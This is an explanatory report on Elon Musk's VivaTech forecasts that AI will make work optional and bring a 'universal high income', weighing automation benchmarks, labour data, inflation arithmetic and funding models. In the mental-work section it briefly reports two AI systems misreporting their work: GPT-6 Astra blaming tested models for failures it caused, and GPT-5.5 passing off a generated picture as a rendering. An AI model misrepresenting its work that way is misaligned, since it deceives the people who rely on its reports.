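# Elon Musk at VivaTech 2023 and 2024 on AI, jobs and "universal high income"

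## What Musk said in Paris in 2023 and 2024

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has spoken twice about artificial intelligence (AI) at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. On 16 June 2023 he came in person and forecast an "age of abundance", a time when people could have any goods or services they wanted. On 23 May 2024 he spoke by video link and said that if AI turned out well for people, probably nobody would have a job, and everyone would have a "universal high income".

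Maurice Lévy, who then ran the advertising group Publicis, started VivaTech in 2016 with Les Echos, a French financial newspaper owned by the luxury group LVMH. They started it "without a plan, without a budget", Lévy told Fortune (2026), and close to 45,000 people came. For the seventh edition, in June 2023, VivaTech (2023) reported 150,000 visitors and 11,400 startups. As co-president of the fair, Lévy was Musk's host in both 2023 and 2024. He questioned Musk himself the first year and opened the questioning the second.

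Musk's own stake in AI grew between the two dates. In June 2023 it lay mainly in Tesla, which was developing self-driving software and Optimus, a general-purpose humanoid robot. He had co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 but had since grown disenchanted with it (Mollman, 2023). In July 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride, 2023) covered the launch of his company xAI as a rival to OpenAI. He unveiled xAI's competing assistant, Grok, that November (Mollman, 2023). By May 2024 Musk was competing directly with the companies whose models he criticised on screen in Paris. Within days of that session, investors put $6 billion into xAI (Fortune, 2024). This does not make his forecasts wrong, but on both occasions he was describing a future in which the things he was building had succeeded.

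### On stage, June 2023

The 2023 session was moved from a smaller venue to the Dôme de Paris, a 4,000-seat hall that usually stages musicals, because of demand for seats, according to the technology site EM360Tech. Berthelot (2023) put the crowd at about 4,000 in the Bloomberg report *Elon Musk says ‘corrosive’ Twitter is improving for most users*, while VivaTech claimed more than 6,000. People shouted "we love you Elon" as Musk took the stage, Malay Mail (2023) reported. The conversation also covered Twitter, which he had bought the previous autumn, and his brain-implant company Neuralink.

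*Elon Musk says A.I. will bring 'an age of abundance'* (Kahn, 2023) quotes Musk as saying at the fair that AI "is probably the most disruptive technology ever". His reason was that people would for the first time face something "way smarter than the smartest human", as quoted in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023). Musk called this digital superintelligence. He thought a good outcome was most likely, but that a catastrophe was possible and governments should regulate the technology. The press transcriptions differ slightly in wording but not in meaning. Berthelot has him warning of a "great danger" from superintelligence, while EM360Tech has a "real danger".

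His most concrete remarks concerned Tesla's share price. Antoine Arnault, whose father heads LVMH, had teased him about Tesla's market value, then about $827 billion and far above LVMH's. According to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2023), Musk replied that Tesla would build almost 2 million vehicles that year, only about 2% of the world's production, so car sales could not explain the price. He said investors were buying "autonomy", by which, Kahn explains, he meant both self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Musk argued that a fleet of self-driving cars would be worth more than everything Tesla then sold, even after a discount for the chance of failure.

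The arithmetic is sound, since a very large value multiplied by a modest probability can still be large. But the argument depends on that probability, which Musk supplied himself. Fox Business' *Musk says Tesla close to reaching vehicle autonomy* (2023) reported that he told the audience, "I think we will solve autonomy soon," and conceded that he had said so before. CNBC's reporter added that Musk had once promised self-driving taxis by 2020 and that Tesla's cars still offered only driver assistance. Tesla opened a driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, two years after Musk's remark, for a limited number of invited riders.

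In Musk's optimistic case, the "age of abundance", "any goods or services that you want, you can just have". Kahn quotes him as saying that even if there were an AI apocalypse, he would "still want to be alive at this time to see it". Musk joked that he hoped not to cause it. In July 2025, as xAI launched its Grok 4 model, he again said he would like to be around to see advanced AI even if it proved bad for humanity, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

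Kahn, Berthelot and Mollman record no forecast about jobs, no percentage and no mention of any universal income from the 2023 session. Musk promised that people would be able to have things, but he left open how they would get them if machines did the work that now earns wages.

### Where "universal high income" came from

He filled that gap three months later in California. On 18 September 2023, he used the phrase "universal high income" in a public discussion with the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In May 2024, Fox Business' *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs* cited his talk with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak on 2 November 2023, about six weeks after that discussion, as the earlier statement of his views on work.

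In Rev's transcript, *AI Safety Panel*, Netanyahu worried that AI would destroy more jobs than it created and that governments would have to support the people left without work. Daniel (2023) put that fear in the headline, *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates*. Brockman brought up universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. OpenAI had been studying it, and he thought it might or might not work. Netanyahu then reminded Musk of a private conversation in which Netanyahu had asked what to do when people had no jobs and the state was paying them, and Musk had asked what was so bad about living in paradise.

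Musk said that in the very positive scenario, nobody would need to work, any illness would be curable, and people could have whatever they wanted, much like the usual description of heaven. Rather than universal basic income, he said, "it's probably universal high income". He immediately qualified this by saying, "I'm describing the best case scenario here."

In *Universal Basic Income or Universal High Income*, the basic-income advocate Santens lists Musk's uses of the term by date, starting with the September panel. In the later entries, Musk told Sunak that "we'll have universal high income", though Taylor (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, reports that he also compared AI in that talk to a genie whose wishes tend to end badly. On 25 December 2023, he wrote on X that there would be universal high income "in a positive AI future". On 29 May 2024, six days after the second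 Paris session, he wrote there that it would come, without attaching a condition.

Musk's talk with Sunak also covered most of what he would later say about work in Paris. "There will come a point where no job is needed," he told the prime minister, and anyone who wanted a job could have one for personal satisfaction. At VivaTech in 2024, he repeated this position, which he had developed in public over the previous autumn, and added a number.

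### By video, May 2024

The organisers announced Musk's second appearance only two days ahead. VivaTech's *BREAKING NEWS* (2024) described a remote session in the Dôme de Paris, with Lévy asking the first question and the audience asking the rest. The session's title, "Everything you always wanted to know about Elon Musk (but were afraid to ask)", came from a Woody Allen film. Musk told the hall that he could not come because he was attending his son's graduation, according to Davies (2024) in *Life on Mars, ‘honest’ AI, and a job-free future*. The questions ranged from Mars to time travel. Only two came from reporters, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Take Your Job (Bad)*, and Musk was dismissive of both, cutting off the one from Business Insider mid-sentence. His answer about jobs has few details, and an open question-and-answer hour leaves little room to press a speaker for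 more.

An audience member asked Musk whether AI would one day replace him. In Fox Business' account, the question was whether he worried about losing his job to AI and what he would do then. Musk replied, "In a benign scenario, probably none of us will have a job." He said that in that scenario there would be no shortage of goods and services, and people would have universal high income, which he stressed was different from universal basic income. He thought this scenario was the most likely one. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’* (Pringle, 2024), which reports his answer most fully, quotes him as calling it "probably 80% likely if you ask my opinion".

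Musk said that any job would be optional, and people who wanted one could do it "kinda like a hobby", while AI and robots supplied whatever they needed. He worried about whether people would have a purpose in this future, asking, if machines can do everything better than you, "does your life have meaning?" He offered a tentative answer based on the brain. The cortex, which handles thinking and planning, works to satisfy the limbic system, which handles instinct and feeling. Perhaps AI would serve the human cortex in the same way, he suggested, and people would give AI its purpose. He said only that in the bad case "all bets are off" and humanity would be in deep trouble. When asked for his biggest fear, he named AI.

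Some coverage blurred Musk's claim. The headline of Kelly's CNN report, *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs* (2024), left out his condition, as did the Fox Business headline, though both Fox Business and Pringle quote the words "in a benign scenario". Kelly also wrote that for this future to work there "would need to be" a universal high income, whereas in every transcription Musk says that there *will* be one. Kelly's wording turns a prediction into a requirement, or even a policy proposal.

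Pringle noted that Musk gave no date for any of this beyond "long term", and Kelly noted that he did not describe what the income would look like. That leaves open who would pay it, how much it would be, and whether people would receive money or only cheap goods.

In both years, Musk predicted an abundance of goods and said a good outcome was the most likely. His remark about living to see an apocalypse and his argument about Tesla's value came in 2023, while the end of jobs, the universal high income and the figure of 80% came in 2024. In September 2023 he had called a world of universal high income the best case in a wide range, but eight months later he called it the probable one. Part of the difference may lie in how he described that world, since the "heaven" of the September panel included cures for every illness and a choice about when to die, and the benign scenario he described in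 Paris was less ambitious. But the central promise was the same, and he had clearly become more confident in it.

### The forecast with a date

Musk gave a deadline for only one of his AI forecasts at the 2024 session. Davies reported that Musk admitted Grok was well behind OpenAI's and Google's models, with "a lot of catching up" to do, and said it could be competing with them by the end of the year. By saying "could", Musk committed to little, but the forecast can now be checked because it had a deadline.

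Musk had already set one deadline that spring. The Decoder's *Elon Musk says xAI's Grok 2.0 will surpass GPT-4 by May* reported that he expected the next Grok to be ready in May and to beat GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the year before. It added that the current version, Grok 1.5, could not keep up with the best models. Grok 2 did not come out in May. In the week after the Paris session, Fortune still placed the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in the top rank and left Grok out.

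xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024. By the end of that year it also had a new supercomputer and 100,000 Nvidia chips. Techopedia's *Elon Musk’s Plans for xAI* (2024) counted Grok among the top models that handle both text and images, and called its high-resolution pictures competitive with OpenAI's. On a generous reading, the forecast came true, because a company less than two years old had a product that people compared with the leaders'. But xAI did not catch up with the leaders in 2024. OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and xAI did not release a model of that kind until Grok 3 in February 2025.

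xAI caught up with its rivals about a year late. Towards the end of 2025, Grok models briefly beat Gemini and ChatGPT on key tests, until Google's Gemini 3.0 and 3.1 took the top places, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*. The 2026 article also reports that Musk conceded xAI "was not built right the first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations, after it had failed to produce a coding tool to rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

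Musk also repeated his forecast that xAI would match its rivals by the end of 2026 and then pull far ahead. In March 2026, someone on X claimed that xAI was seven months behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind* (2026) reports that Musk replied without dismissing the claim, though it is a weak source, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories. A second post on that blog, *Elon Musk* (2026), reports him saying that xAI has a lot of catching up to do, which is almost what he said in Paris.

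As of early December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Grok is not among them, and the period covered by the renewed forecast ends in less than four weeks.

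## Will AI make work optional?

In his 2024 answer about jobs, Musk treats three claims as one: machines will be able to do every job, employers will therefore stop hiring people, and people will not need to work. Each can be true while the next is false. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet sponsors still pay people to play because audiences like watching people. So someone may still pay a person to do a job that a machine can do. If employers did stop hiring, a tenant with no savings would be unemployed but would still owe rent, so work would not be optional for them. Work is already optional for a retired teacher with a good pension, because the pension covers living expenses.

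Musk's scenario of a world without jobs requires AI to do all mental work, robots to do all physical work, and both to cost less than people.

### Mental work

The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch marked the results against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% meant that it could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the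 runs gave no answer, and it then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

Epoch tested newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a large gain on October's best score. The test is biased against AI because Epoch had dropped a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that charting in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks as models master them, the test will always consist of work that AI cannot yet do.

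The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, with Fable 5 in the lead. Longer projects were no harder for the models than short ones. The models still failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding jobs that take a professional hours. The evaluators also found that GPT-5.5 had falsely presented a generated picture as a rendering of its crude 3D model of a bathroom.

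OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) shows the same unevenness inside an AI company. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In an earlier report with the same main title (September 2026), OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

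AI cannot yet do all mental work, but it is improving so fast that a list of its failures goes out of date within months. Even an AI that did computer work perfectly would leave other work for people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He added that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. But an employer can hire fewer people even if AI cannot do a whole job. For example, a team of five may shrink to two if AI writes the drafts and one person checks them.

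### Physical work

Tesla is well behind its targets for Optimus. In July 2024, two months after the Paris session, Musk wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025, and hopefully in high production for other companies in 2026. In March 2025 he told Tesla's staff he hoped to build about 5,000 that year. But on the company's January 2026 earnings call, he said Optimus was still in research and development and Tesla was not using it in its factories in any material way. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported continuing production delays that month, as well as Musk's goal for Optimus to make up 80% of Tesla's value.

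The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that she expected full automation eventually but doubted Musk's timing. People have been building machines at scale since the industrial revolution, she reasoned, and progress in such an old technology tends to get harder. Robots also remain expensive and specialised. Musk is betting that a humanoid robot can get around the specialisation, since a single body could in principle do many jobs if the software were good enough. Whether he is right depends largely on how much of AI's rapid progress carries over to robots' hands and legs, and there is little evidence so far from Optimus that much of it does.

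### Cost

AI is already cheap for some work. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 for each project Fable 5 attempted, which would buy only a few hours of a professional's time. But four in five projects failed, and someone has to check the work to identify the failures.

At the top end, AI costs about as much as people do. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest users at $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but what it does spend comes on top of its researchers' salaries, which makes sense if AI makes each researcher more valuable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observed that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

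The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Rogelberg cites figures from the expense-management firm Ramp showing that companies paid $2.50 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in April 2025, down from $10 a year earlier. The cost premise therefore looks likely to hold for much mental work once AI can do it reliably. It can't yet be judged for physical work because there is no useful robot to price.

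### The labour market since May 2024

The official US unemployment rate was 4.0% in May 2024, when Musk spoke in Paris. It was 4.0% again in November 2026.

That figure stayed steady while the employment rate fell, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. According to the official November figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), the share of adults with a job fell from 60.1% to 59.3% between the two dates, and the share working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, and that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000.

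Economists disagree sharply about what these numbers mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy was at or near full employment and was running out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described an economy with little hiring and little firing. International Business Times' *Jobs Were Expected to Climb by 86,000 in November. They Fell Instead* (2026) put new weekly claims for unemployment benefit at 181,000, the lowest since 1969, so there is certainly little firing. If AI is reducing employment, it is doing so mainly by leading companies to hire fewer people.

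AI is also only one possible cause. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited high interest rates and inflation. An ageing population and lower immigration would also shrink the labour force in any case. Separating these causes requires data on occupations, companies and output as well as the monthly totals. If AI is responsible, hiring should fall most in the occupations whose tasks AI can do, and within those occupations at the companies that have adopted it. Output should also stay steady as staff numbers fall, whereas in an ordinary slump both fall.

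November's losses do not fit that pattern. The largest loss Rainey lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where much of the work is physical or face to face. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. One month is weak evidence, though, and the payroll company ADP counted a gain of 18,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality that month.

Productivity data do not show mass replacement of workers either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year before, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. If machines were taking over whole occupations, that growth should be speeding up.

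The fall in workers' share of income fits Musk's forecast better, since that share would fall if machines came to generate most income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income that a country's production generates. In December, the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The average worker produced more per hour, but hourly pay rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought less. However, the US labour share had been drifting down for two decades before ChatGPT, and a surge in profits or prices can lower it even if machines replace no workers.

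### Studies of exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect comes from young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's payroll records for millions of US workers up to July 2025. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study compared workers within the same company, so a company-wide hiring freeze would not produce the result. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

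*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 1%. The Yale Budget Lab examined whether the mix of occupations across the US economy was changing unusually fast. In October 2025 it found no "discernible disruption" since ChatGPT's release.

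These results can all be true. People aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are a small part of any workforce, so a sharp fall among them can be hard to see in an average. The Danish data also end in 2024. All three studies predate the models that Epoch tested in the autumn of 2026, so they provide little evidence about what those models will do.

### Comparative advantage

Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, from April 2026, argues that people would keep their jobs even if machines became better at everything. Machines have been taking over tasks for about 300 years, and the total number of jobs has kept rising. The article's example is translation, where AI lowered prices and people bought more of it. Some translators specialised in legal or medical texts, some used AI to work faster, and some left the trade. However, that evidence dates from 2023, and past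 machines always left some work that only people could do, while Musk's forecast is about a time when no such work is left.

Reason replies that people would still have a comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or make 10 care visits, while a person can write one report or make one visit. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each visit it makes, while a person gives up only one. As long as machine time is scarce, more gets done when machines write the reports and people make the visits.

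The logic is sound, but it guarantees only that people will have something useful to do, not that they will earn a living wage. In the example, someone who is indifferent between a person and a machine would not pay the person more than the price of a machine visit. If an hour of machine time costs $50, a machine visit costs $5, so a person can earn at most $5 an hour. If companies build more machines until an hour of machine time costs $5, the person's limit drops to 50 cents an hour. Machine-made goods would also get cheaper, which would partly offset the lower wage, but housing also depends on land, and building more machines does not increase the supply of land.

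Reason argues more convincingly that people value human interaction. Some customers will pay extra for a human nurse, teacher or musician, and machines cannot meet that demand. This would preserve some well-paid jobs even in Musk's benign scenario. The number would depend on how much customers are willing to pay and whether they still have an income.

### Musk's later dates

Since his VivaTech appearances, Musk has given a timescale for his forecast. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, he said that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the back garden, which some people enjoy even though buying them is easier. Later that month, he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that the change would take less than 20 years, and perhaps as few as 10 or 15.

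These forecasts put optional work somewhere between 2035 and 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates for a narrower milestone, when AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The panel therefore expected AI to master office work, which requires no robots, only after Musk expects all work to be optional. However, the milestone is a high bar, and AI could displace many workers before reaching it. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the release of Fable 5, which roughly doubled the best score on the Remote Labor Index.

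On 29 September 2026, Musk seemed to take a milder line. Speaking beside President Trump at the White House, he again said the most likely result was an age of abundance with a universal high income (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). He added that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets. When a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied, "Jobs have always changed." He recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand, and argued that nobody wants that work back.

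Taken alone, this remark is Reason's argument from history, and it contradicts Musk's forecast that nobody will have a job. He had probably not changed his mind, since he repeated the universal high income on the same occasion, and in April he had written about how to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The remark makes more sense as a statement about the transition, in which old jobs disappear and new ones appear for a while. The bank clerks could find other work because the machines that replaced them could do only arithmetic. The machines in Musk's forecast could do the new jobs as well, so the clerks are a poor guide to where he thinks the transition leads. He also didn't answer the reporter's question about how people without a job would get the care.

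### Work and meaning

Musk's vegetable garden suggests one answer to his worry that people without jobs might lack a purpose. Amateur gardeners, runners and pianists know that others are better, but they do not usually find their hobby pointless. Being outdone is a serious loss mainly for people who get their sense of purpose from being needed, which a job provides in a way a hobby may not. The economist Anton Korinek raised a more practical concern with Rogelberg. He cited a Harvard study begun in 1938 which found that people draw satisfaction from close relationships, and said most of those relationships now come from work. People who stopped working would have to find them elsewhere.

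Musk's tentative answer was that people might give AI its purpose, as the limbic system does for the cortex. This simplifies the neuroscience, since the two are densely connected and influence each other. A larger problem is that the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and survive or die together. An AI would serve human wishes only if its developers managed to build it that way, so the comparison describes a good outcome without giving a reason to expect it.

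Even if AI did take its aims from people, this would give humanity as a whole a purpose without giving any particular person something to do each day. Someone whose wishes a machine fulfils is in the position of a customer, while people who worry about losing their work usually fear no longer being useful to anyone else.

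## What a universal high income would be and who would pay for it

Most proposals for a universal basic income set the payment near the cost of basic needs. No country has adopted one permanently, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. "Universal high income" is Musk's own phrase, and he has never said what counts as high. It could mean a cash payment large enough to live well on, goods so cheap that a small income buys a great deal, or an economy without money in which people take what they want.

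If all prices fell by 90%, $10,000 would buy what $100,000 buys today. Somebody would have to fund a $100,000 payment every year, while lower prices need no government programme. But lower prices don't help a person whose income has fallen to zero.

### What Musk has said it is

Musk didn't explain in Paris in 2024 how a universal high income would work, so his remarks there fit all three meanings. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* explains the idea mainly in terms of cheap goods, with robots and AI producing so much that costs fall until everyone can afford the good life.

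On 17 April 2026, in a post on X that Reason reprinted, Musk called for a universal high income paid in cash, "via checks issued by the Federal government", as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that there would be no inflation, because output would grow far more than the money supply. In an interview clip that spread on X the same day, he described the policy as "basically just issuing money to people". In June he wrote that it would be better "to send money directly to the people from the Treasury". Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*, noted that Musk gave no funding mechanism or timeline.

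That same month, Musk told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status*). In July he told The Economist that this would happen by 2036. He reasoned that people want money only for goods and services, and that machines will make more of both than anyone can consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). But he also suggested that a world without jobs may need large-scale redistribution of wealth, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

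These statements are compatible if the cheques come first and money falls out of use later, but Musk's argument for the second stage is weak. He expects prices to fall, but each dollar would then buy more and be more worth having. Money would become pointless only if the price of nearly everything people want reached zero, and Musk doesn't seem to expect that. In a January 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said AI and robots would "saturate all human desire", but also that the future currency would "essentially just be wattage". If people pay for things in energy, then energy is still scarce, and it matters who has it.

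### The Culture novels

Musk's model for a world without money is the Culture, a civilisation in a series of science fiction novels that the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. "In those books, money doesn't exist," Fortune (2026) quotes Musk as saying. One character recalls an old Culture saying that money is a sign of poverty. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's ships and artificial habitats. People live for centuries, work only if they feel like it and ask for whatever they want.

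People in Banks's Culture have no income, and there is no Treasury to send them cheques. More importantly, the Minds are citizens in their own right and no shareholders own them, so nobody has to work out how to get the machines' output from their owners to everyone else. In Musk's version, companies such as Tesla and SpaceX own the machines, at least to begin with. Banks's characters also escape the shortage of land by building habitats in space, but he did not think abundance would remove every shortage. In *Look to Windward* (2000), seats at a composer's premiere are so scarce that people trade favours for them and all but reinvent money.

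### Would the cheques cause inflation?

Musk's claim about inflation can be checked with a standard equation. The amount of money in an economy, multiplied by the number of times it changes hands in a year, equals the total value of what people buy that year. If money keeps changing hands at the same rate, prices rise by roughly the growth of the money supply minus the growth of output.

In late 2025, US gross domestic product (GDP) was about $31 trillion a year and the population was about 342 million, according to official figures. The money supply was about $22 trillion on the M2 measure, which counts cash, most bank deposits and retail money-market funds. A payment worth 11% of GDP would cost $3.4 trillion a year, or about $10,000 per person. If the government funded all of it with new money, in practice by selling bonds to the Federal Reserve, M2 would grow by about 15%. Prices would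 then rise by about 13% if output grew by 2.5%. To keep prices steady, output would have to grow by 15% a year for as long as the payments stayed at 11% of GDP, and the US economy has not grown that fast since the Second World War. A payment worth half of GDP, about $45,000 per person, would expand the money supply by 70% in its first year if funded the same way.

The assumption that money circulates at a constant speed is rough. M2 grew by about a quarter in the year to February 2021, partly because of pandemic relief, but prices barely moved at first because people saved much of the money. Inflation then reached 9.1% in June 2022. Stable prices in the first year or two of a universal high income would therefore be weak evidence that the payments don't cause inflation.

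Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, reported that economists had panned Musk's solution but cryptocurrency advocates had taken it up. The simplest objection is that people would spend the money now, while most of the robots that are supposed to make the goods do not exist. Musk's argument also changes between versions. In his talk with Diamandis, as Rogelberg reports it, he argued that prices would fall partly because the money supply would not grow, since robots would be doing the work. That premise no longer holds once the government issues trillions of dollars to households.

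Musk could reply that if AI made output surge, prices would start to fall, and the Federal Reserve, which aims for 2% inflation, would have to get more money into the economy anyway. It could do so through households as easily as through banks. If output grew by 10% a year, the money supply could grow by 12% without breaching the target, enough for about $7,700 per person. At 2.5% growth, the figure would be about $2,900. Either payment would leave banks no room to expand their lending, which creates most new money today. Musk is right that fast growth would allow some cheques without inflation, but the growth has to come first, and even 10% a year would not pay for a high income.

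If taxes paid for the cheques, the money supply would not need to grow and most of this problem would disappear, but the government would have to find the income to tax.

### What stays scarce

The inflation formula describes the average price, which can hold steady even as individual prices rise or fall sharply. Since 2000, the official US price index for televisions has fallen by more than 90%, while the index for rent has more than doubled. Factories can make more televisions, but the amount of land in central San Francisco is fixed.

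Michael Saylor, the founder of the software firm Strategy, objected to Musk's forecast in August 2026. He said AI might make necessities very cheap or even free, but "Everybody doesn't get a Hampton's house" (Fortune, 2026). He expects people to shift their spending towards whatever remains scarce. Saylor may be right, but he has an interest in saying so because his company has bet its future on Bitcoin, which is scarce by design.

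Whether cheap goods push up the price of land depends on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. Suppose households spend $50 of every $100 on machine-made goods and split the rest evenly between land and everything else. If the price of the goods halves and people buy the same amount as before, they have $75 left, and the amount they bid for the same plots rises from $25 to $37.50. If they instead buy three times as many goods, they have only $25 left and bid $12.50 for the land.

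*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) proves a general version of this in a model economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply. The total rent on the scarce good rises if and only if total spending on the automated good falls. Saylor's prediction is therefore one possibility among several, and is most plausible for things people can get enough of, such as food and washing machines. Song tested the result in simulations and used no data on actual prices, so we cannot tell from the model which case the US is heading for.

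Song's second result, which matters more for Musk's cheques, is that once spending on automated goods has settled, each person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of total spending power and their share of the scarce asset. If the two count equally, a tenant with average spending power who owns no land gets half the average amount of the scarce good. Equal cheques can bring everyone's spending power closer to the average, but they cannot get the tenant more than that half unless land ownership, or the income from it, is also shared. The model leaves out new construction and migration, which would help the tenant. Even so, cheap production does not determine who gets the house by the sea, and a universal high income paid in cash would leave present owners with an advantage.

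### How much AI income a government would need

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2026), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi tries to calculate how good AI must become before it can fund a payment to everyone. Nayebi's yardstick is 11% of GDP, which came to $12,000 a year for each US adult in 2024. The result depends heavily on public capture, the share of AI's income that a government obtains through taxes, ownership or other claims.

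The model treats the economy as a large set of tasks. Machines can do 42% of them, a figure from the World Economic Forum, and people do the rest. The model assumes that this split never changes and that no new kinds of work appear. The two kinds of task are poor substitutes for each other, so human work remains a bottleneck however good the machines get. AI makes machines more productive at the tasks they can already do, and as it improves, a growing share of national income goes to the machines' owners. Operating and compliance costs take 60% of that income, a figure Nayebi bases loosely on estimates of OpenAI's costs. The government captures 14.5% of the remainder, roughly the effective rate of US federal corporate income tax.

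Nayebi then calculates that the government's take covers the payment when productivity reaches about 5.6 times that of automation before AI, or roughly 5 to 7 times given the uncertainty about costs. Raising public capture to 33% lowers the threshold to about 3.2 times. Going from there to full public ownership lowers it by less than that first step, and Nayebi concludes that governments should work on moderate capture now instead of waiting for better AI.

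The conclusion about capture is sensible, but the figure of 5.6 can't be right, because it requires AI to earn more than the whole of GDP. If costs take 60% of AI's income and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, it receives 5.8% of that income, so it could never pay out more than 5.8% of GDP. To reach 11%, AI's income would have to be about 190% of GDP, which the formula doesn't rule out. The table applies the same check to some of the paper's other capture rates, for which Nayebi uses national tax rates as rough stand-ins.

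| Public capture | Nayebi's productivity threshold | Most it could pay after 60% costs |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (US) | 5.6 times | 5.8% of GDP |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 times | 8.8% of GDP |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 times | 11.9% of GDP |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 13.2% of GDP |

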